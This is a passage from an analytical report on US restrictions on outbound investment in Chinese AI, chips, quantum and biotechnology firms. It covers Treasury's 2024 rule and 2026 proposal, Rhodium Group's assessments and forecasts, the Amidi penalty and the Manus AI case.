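The flat ban is easier to apply, since an investor no longer needs to know a model's training compute or guess at its future customers. Rhodium's point about dual uses partly supports broad coverage, because a ban limited to plainly military systems would miss much of the technology that a military could use. But the flat ban also covers companies like the clothing recommender, which the 2024 rule does not cover. Investors would still have to decide whether a company develops AI or only uses a system it bought.

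### Quantum technology and biotechnology

Quantum technology has caused less argument. The 2023 draft had no reporting tier for it, and WilmerHale says the 2024 rule prohibits nearly all covered quantum deals. The draft limited some bans by purpose. For example, its ban on sensing platforms covered only those designed exclusively for military, intelligence or mass surveillance uses.

Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), explains that Treasury could include biotechnology in the 2026 proposal because the COINS Act lets the Treasury secretary add technologies after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments. The bans would cover companies that use biological systems to make biofuels or pharmaceutical compounds, including vaccines and gene therapies. They would also cover brain-computer interfaces and biomanufacturing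 equipment.

Rhodium Group objects that most of these bans have no technical parameters. Officials previously hesitated to control biotechnology because they did not know how to identify the sensitive parts, and the proposal avoids that problem by covering most of the field. Judging by Rhodium's 2025 survey of listed companies, a ban this broad would mostly affect firms that are neither blacklisted nor linked to the military.

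Treasury's reasons go beyond military links. The law firm Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) quotes several risks from the proposal, including biological weapons and harm to American supply chains. Wiley calls the overall changes to the covered technologies and countries "modest", while Rhodium calls the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad. Rhodium's description seems more accurate for venture investors, because biotechnology start-ups had been among the main recipients of American venture money in China.

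Liu (2026) reported in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* that the proposal would not restrict large drug companies' licensing deals with China. An American company could therefore pay for the rights to a Chinese drug, although buying shares in the start-up that invented it could be illegal.

### Control and blacklists

The 2023 draft treated a company outside China as Chinese if Chinese persons owned at least half of it. Ownership is fairly easy to check, but companies can easily arrange it to stay below that threshold. A Chinese founder can keep 30% of a company registered in the Cayman Islands and still control it through a contract or special voting rights.

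The 2026 proposal would also cover entities under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person. According to Rhodium Group, this includes any entity whose management a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct through voting shares, a contract or some other means. The proposal would also extend "principal place of business" to the location of a company's main activities, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium thinks this is probably a response to start-ups such as Manus AI, which moved from China to Singapore. It expects the new definitions to cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands.

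These tests would make it harder to avoid the rules by moving a headquarters, but they are harder for an investor to apply because a shareholder register does not show who can direct a company by "other means". Under the control test, Chinese engineers at the Dutch partner in the Israeli example would still not matter, but a Chinese chief executive who can direct its management might make the partner a covered company.

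The proposal would also give government blacklists a larger role. According to WilmerHale, a deal that would otherwise only require notification would be prohibited if the target is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies or a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. Rhodium notes that a listed affiliate or subsidiary would also trigger the ban. The 2024 rule already works this way for some other lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List.

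Since the proposal would ban AI investment outright, this provision would matter most for ordinary chips. An American fund might plan a small investment in a company that tests washing machine chips, expecting only to have to report it, then discover that a sister company is on the Pentagon's list. The fund would have to drop the deal, even if the testing company had no military customers.

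## Does Rhodium think the restrictions work, and how have its forecasts held up?

Rhodium Group thinks the restrictions address a real problem, but it has not shown that they solve it. Rhodium did not set out to measure the effect of the 2024 rule in any of its four main publications on the subject, so its views on effectiveness are judgements. Those judgements also depend on what the rules are for. Supporters want to deny Chinese companies American money and know-how, keep investors away from sensitive technologies, and find out what Americans are funding. Rhodium's forecasts are easier to check. It expected the rules to expand, which they are doing, but it did not expect Treasury to propose broad bans on biotechnology.

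### Denying money and know-how

In 2023, Rhodium Group called the executive order and that year's draft "a legitimate effort to address the national security challenge at hand". It accepted that export controls had left a gap and that regulators would always struggle to keep up with fast-moving technology. Those are reasons to have such a rule, but they are not evidence of how much a Chinese company loses when an American investor drops out.

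How much a Chinese company loses depends on who replaces its American investor. Suppose a Chinese chip start-up is raising $50 million and its American investor has to withdraw. The rule achieves almost nothing if a Shanghai fund replaces that investor a month later on the same terms. It achieves more if the start-up has to settle for $30 million, or loses an adviser who would have helped it recruit engineers.

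Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics doubted that the loss would be large. He told Schneider and Hauser (2023), in *Outbound Investment Controls*, that the capital was "pretty interchangeable" and that he had seen no rigorous argument that American venture investors' knowledge and networks gave Chinese firms a huge boost. A Chinese investor who had trained at an American firm might offer much the same. Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School told The Wire China in 2023 that backing from a company like Intel carried some prestige, but that China already had the skills to run venture investments.

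Jordan Schneider objected during the interview that the most sought-after Chinese firms kept taking American money. Such firms can choose their investors, so they presumably saw some benefit, though it may have been only a slightly better price. Craig Singleton went further, comparing capital to technology transfer as a military risk, but his remark to Wiseman and Tang included no estimate of the effect.

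Rhodium is closer to Singleton on whether there is a risk, since it accepts that American capital and know-how could aid China's military modernisation. But it does not claim that withholding them would slow China much. Its data also complicate that claim, because American venture investment in China had collapsed by 2022. If that money had been indispensable, Chinese start-ups should have had visible trouble replacing it, but Rhodium's 2023 note does not examine whether they did. Any test of this would also have to allow for the pandemic and Beijing's crackdown on private companies.

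American investment in China is small, which also weakens the case that restrictions are costly. The Wire China compared Rhodium's $110 billion estimate for the NCCDA with official figures in which China and Hong Kong account for only 3.3% of US foreign investment stock. Those figures record where the money first goes, so they may understate China's share. Stewart Paterson of the Hinrich Foundation, a research group in Singapore, still thought the loss to the US economy would be a "rounding error", although a few companies with large Chinese sales could suffer badly.

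### Deterring investors

Reva Goujon of Rhodium described the deterrent more forcefully to The Wire China than Rhodium had in its note. She called the executive order "a loaded weapon" and said its ambiguity added to the "chilling effect", because nobody could be certain how the government would apply it later. For example, an investor might pass up a lawful biotechnology deal for fear that a future rule would stop it from investing more.

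Some investors did behave this way. The Wire China reported in 2023 that American venture firms were avoiding Chinese biotechnology, which the draft did not cover but a later rule might. But Richard Windsor, a former equity analyst, thought Beijing had done far more than Washington could to put investors off, through its treatment of private companies and the growing political risks of researching them.

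These other reasons make the rule's effect hard to isolate. American investment was already very low in 2022, so comparing the years before and after January 2025 could make a decline that was already under way look like an effect of the rule. The comparison would also miss investors who left early because they expected the rule. A better test would compare American investors with investors the rule does not bind. If American investment in Chinese chip start-ups had fallen by 60% since January 2025 and European investment by 40%, for example, the rule might explain some of the difference.

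An earlier American programme had mixed results. In 1968, President Johnson made limits on American companies' investment abroad mandatory to reduce the balance-of-payments deficit. Companies sent much less capital abroad that year, but they kept investing by borrowing overseas, and a Senate committee report in 1975 called the programme's effectiveness "open to question". Borrowing abroad would not get American investors around the 2024 rule, which applies to them wherever the money comes from, but a Chinese company could still replace them with a non-American investor.

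By October 2026, Rhodium Group seemed to think some companies were not cautious enough. It wrote that Treasury's proposal should give "serious pause" to those that had taken President Trump's deal-making with Beijing to mean they could form partnerships in AI, robotics, chips and biotechnology. This qualifies its earlier argument about uncertainty, because an investor who wants to do a deal can also read mixed signals from Washington optimistically.

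Lawyers at Skadden wrote in January 2026 that they did not expect the COINS Act to affect American investment flows much, but that was before Treasury proposed its broad bans on AI and biotechnology.

### The first penalty

Deterrence also depends on whether investors expect to be caught. Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* reported in May 2025 that Treasury was already pursuing possible violations. Treasury issued its first penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*.

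According to US Treasury's *Enforcement* page, Treasury fined Amidi, an American company, $200,000 for failing to report an investment by a Chinese fund it controlled. In April 2025 the fund put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi could lawfully have let the deal go ahead if it had filed the notification.

The fine was more than twice the investment. The law permits this because the maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Under the 2026 proposal, a similar investment would exceed the $50,000 exemption, and the government would ban it.

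Amidi is also the parent of the group behind Plug and Play Tech Center, which supports start-ups, so it might bring a young company contacts as well as money. Treasury found the deal through its regular monitoring, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), Newsroom America's account of the announcement. Treasury can evidently detect even a small investment that a subsidiary makes abroad, but one penalty in the first 21 months is little evidence of how many others it misses.

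### Informing the government

Rhodium Group expected Treasury to use notifications to decide what to restrict next, with officials reviewing the list of technologies every year. Emily Benson, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also saw data collection as a main purpose. She pointed out to Schneider and Hauser that under the 2023 draft, investors would have 30 days after closing a deal to report it. A report filed after closing comes too late for the government to stop the deal, but it can help officials see where money is going.

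Treasury has received fewer notifications than it forecast, and they do not seem to have prompted its largest changes to the rules. It proposed banning investment in much of biotechnology without ever having required investors to report such deals. Rhodium attributes the AI change to how fast the technology is developing, though what Treasury learned from AI notifications may also have influenced it. The proposed ban would cut off much of this information, since banned deals produce no notifications.

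Benson and Chorzempa had both warned that restrictions would leave the United States knowing less about Chinese technology. Chorzempa gave the example of digital telephone networks. The National Security Agency had wanted China to keep its analogue network, which was easier to tap. Once officials realised that China would otherwise buy digital equipment elsewhere, they preferred it to buy American equipment whose weaknesses they knew.

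### The Manus case

Manus AI is a start-up with Chinese founders that became widely known in March 2025 for an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks for its user. In April 2025, less than four months after the 2024 rule took effect, the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company.

Semafor reported in May that Treasury was examining the investment. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly approved it beforehand, partly because Manus built its product on other companies' AI models and partly because its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands. The first argument relied on a weakness in the rule's training thresholds, which are poorly suited to a company that does not train large models itself.

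Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore later in 2025. According to Rhodium Group, Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move. Treasury issued its first penalty for Amidi's far smaller investment.

In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported price of more than $2 billion. In April 2026, the Chinese government ordered the companies to unwind the purchase. Moving to Singapore had made it harder for Washington to treat Manus as a Chinese company, but Beijing could still intervene.

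Rhodium thinks the 2026 proposal is partly meant to prevent a "Manus 2.0". Under the proposal, the lack of a large model would no longer matter. A start-up that had moved only its formal headquarters would still count as Chinese, but one that had moved its main activities to Singapore might not, unless Chinese citizens could still direct its management.

The case is strong evidence that the 2024 rule was easy to avoid, but weaker evidence that blocking Benchmark's investment would have helped the United States. Benchmark invested in Manus, which then left China and agreed to an American takeover. If the rule had kept Benchmark out, Manus might have relied on Chinese investors and stayed. But in April 2025 officials could not have counted on the takeover, and Beijing later ordered it reversed.

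### Forecasts about scope and biotechnology

Rhodium Group predicted in August 2023 that the scope of the rules was "likely to expand over time". It named biotechnology, advanced sensors and large-capacity batteries as candidates, and noted growing scrutiny of autonomous vehicles. Treasury's 2026 proposal would cover biotechnology and autonomous vehicles, but batteries are not among its main additions.

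This forecast was good but not daring, because the Senate had already backed an amendment that would have covered more technologies, including hypersonics. Rhodium was less accurate about how the expansion would happen. It emphasised notifications and officials' annual review, although it also mentioned pressure from Congress. In its October 2026 note, Rhodium describes the COINS Act as the "forcing function" that made the administration review and update the programme.

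Rhodium's biotechnology forecast has been wrong so far, as the firm acknowledges in the same note. It had expected Treasury to start by requiring notification of biotechnology deals, learn about the risks, and ban investment in at most a few niches with clear military uses. Treasury instead proposed bans across much of the field.

Rhodium wrongly assumed that officials would not ban what they could not define precisely. It had made a similar assumption about listed companies in April 2025. The bans are still a proposal, and Treasury could move some of biotechnology into the reporting category before issuing the final rule.

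### From active to passive investment

American investors have an incentive to make the shift to passive investment that Hanemann and colleagues predicted. A fund that cannot buy 8% of a private Chinese chip designer can usually still buy shares in a listed one.

The forecast has not been properly tested, because the broad screening it assumed never became law. Active investment has fallen, but that alone does not show that investors moved money into shares. As a hypothetical example, if Americans' holdings of Chinese securities stayed at $100 billion while their active investment fell from $20 billion to $10 billion a year, passive investment would look more important even if nobody had bought an extra share. Rising share prices could have the same effect.

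Offshore centres distort the official data, so a proper test would need to track purchases of Chinese securities, identified by the issuing company's real nationality, and exclude price changes.

How much the shift would matter depends on what the restrictions are meant to deny China. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in 2023, wanted them to cover passive investment and told The Wire China that the plan had "loopholes wide enough to sail the PLA Navy fleet through" (the PLA is China's military). He has a point if the main concern is money, but if it is advice and contacts, the shift itself removes most of the problem.

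### Allies

A ban on American investors achieves less if Europeans take their place. In 2023, Rhodium Group found that American and European direct investment in China were nearly equal, and it warned that they could diverge much further if Washington failed to get its partners to join the restrictions. It cited a $700 million deal between Volkswagen and Xpeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. The Wire China described a clearer case of substitution, in which Volkswagen invested more than $2 billion in a joint venture with Horizon Robotics, a Beijing company that had received seed money from Intel's venture arm.

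Rhodium thought the European Union largely agreed with Washington about which technologies were sensitive, but expected member states to resist acting on that view. That has mostly proved right. In January 2025, the European Commission recommended that member states review outbound investment in the three fields the 2024 rule covers. The recommendation is not binding and does not prohibit any deals.

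The 2024 rule gives allies an incentive to go further. The US Treasury can exempt certain deals involving a country that addresses similar risks itself, according to its *Outbound Investment Program* page. The page links to the criteria but lists no country that has qualified.

Rhodium also predicted that Washington could be tempted to extend its own rules abroad if its partners did not adopt similar ones. The 2026 proposal fits that forecast because it includes a reporting requirement for American executives at foreign companies. Rhodium reports that Treasury worries about European drug companies using Chinese innovations that their American competitors cannot, which suggests that the US and Europe are still far from aligned. Rhodium now expects Washington to use the economic security clauses in its trade deals to press partners for similar controls.

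### Beijing's response

Rhodium ended its 2023 note by discussing possible Chinese retaliation. It thought Beijing would look for ways to retaliate without scaring off foreign investors while China's economy was weak.

Beijing has since tightened its control over Chinese outbound investment. Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk* describes a regulation with broad national security review and penalties that include personal liability. In *Will US-China economic ties become self-reinforcing cycle of suspicion?*, Willard (2026) says the regulations give Beijing crucial new control over transactions. China has its own reasons to keep technology and talent at home, so retaliation is too simple an explanation. Rhodium more cautiously says Beijing is building up its restrictions "in parallel".

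China has responded more directly to the 2026 proposal. On 24 October, two days after Treasury published the proposal, China's commerce ministry called it discriminatory and contrary to the consensus between the two presidents. The ministry reserved the right to take countermeasures but did not specify any, according to The Straits Times' *China urges US to halt proposed expansion of outbound investment curbs* (2026). This counts as a threat of retaliation, and the final rule will be a better test of whether China will act on it.

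Rhodium has since suggested that such threats affect American policy even when Beijing does not act on them. Its *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, covers controls on chips and computing power, not investment. Rhodium considers a muddled middle course the most likely outcome, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation keeps Washington from committing fully to strict controls.
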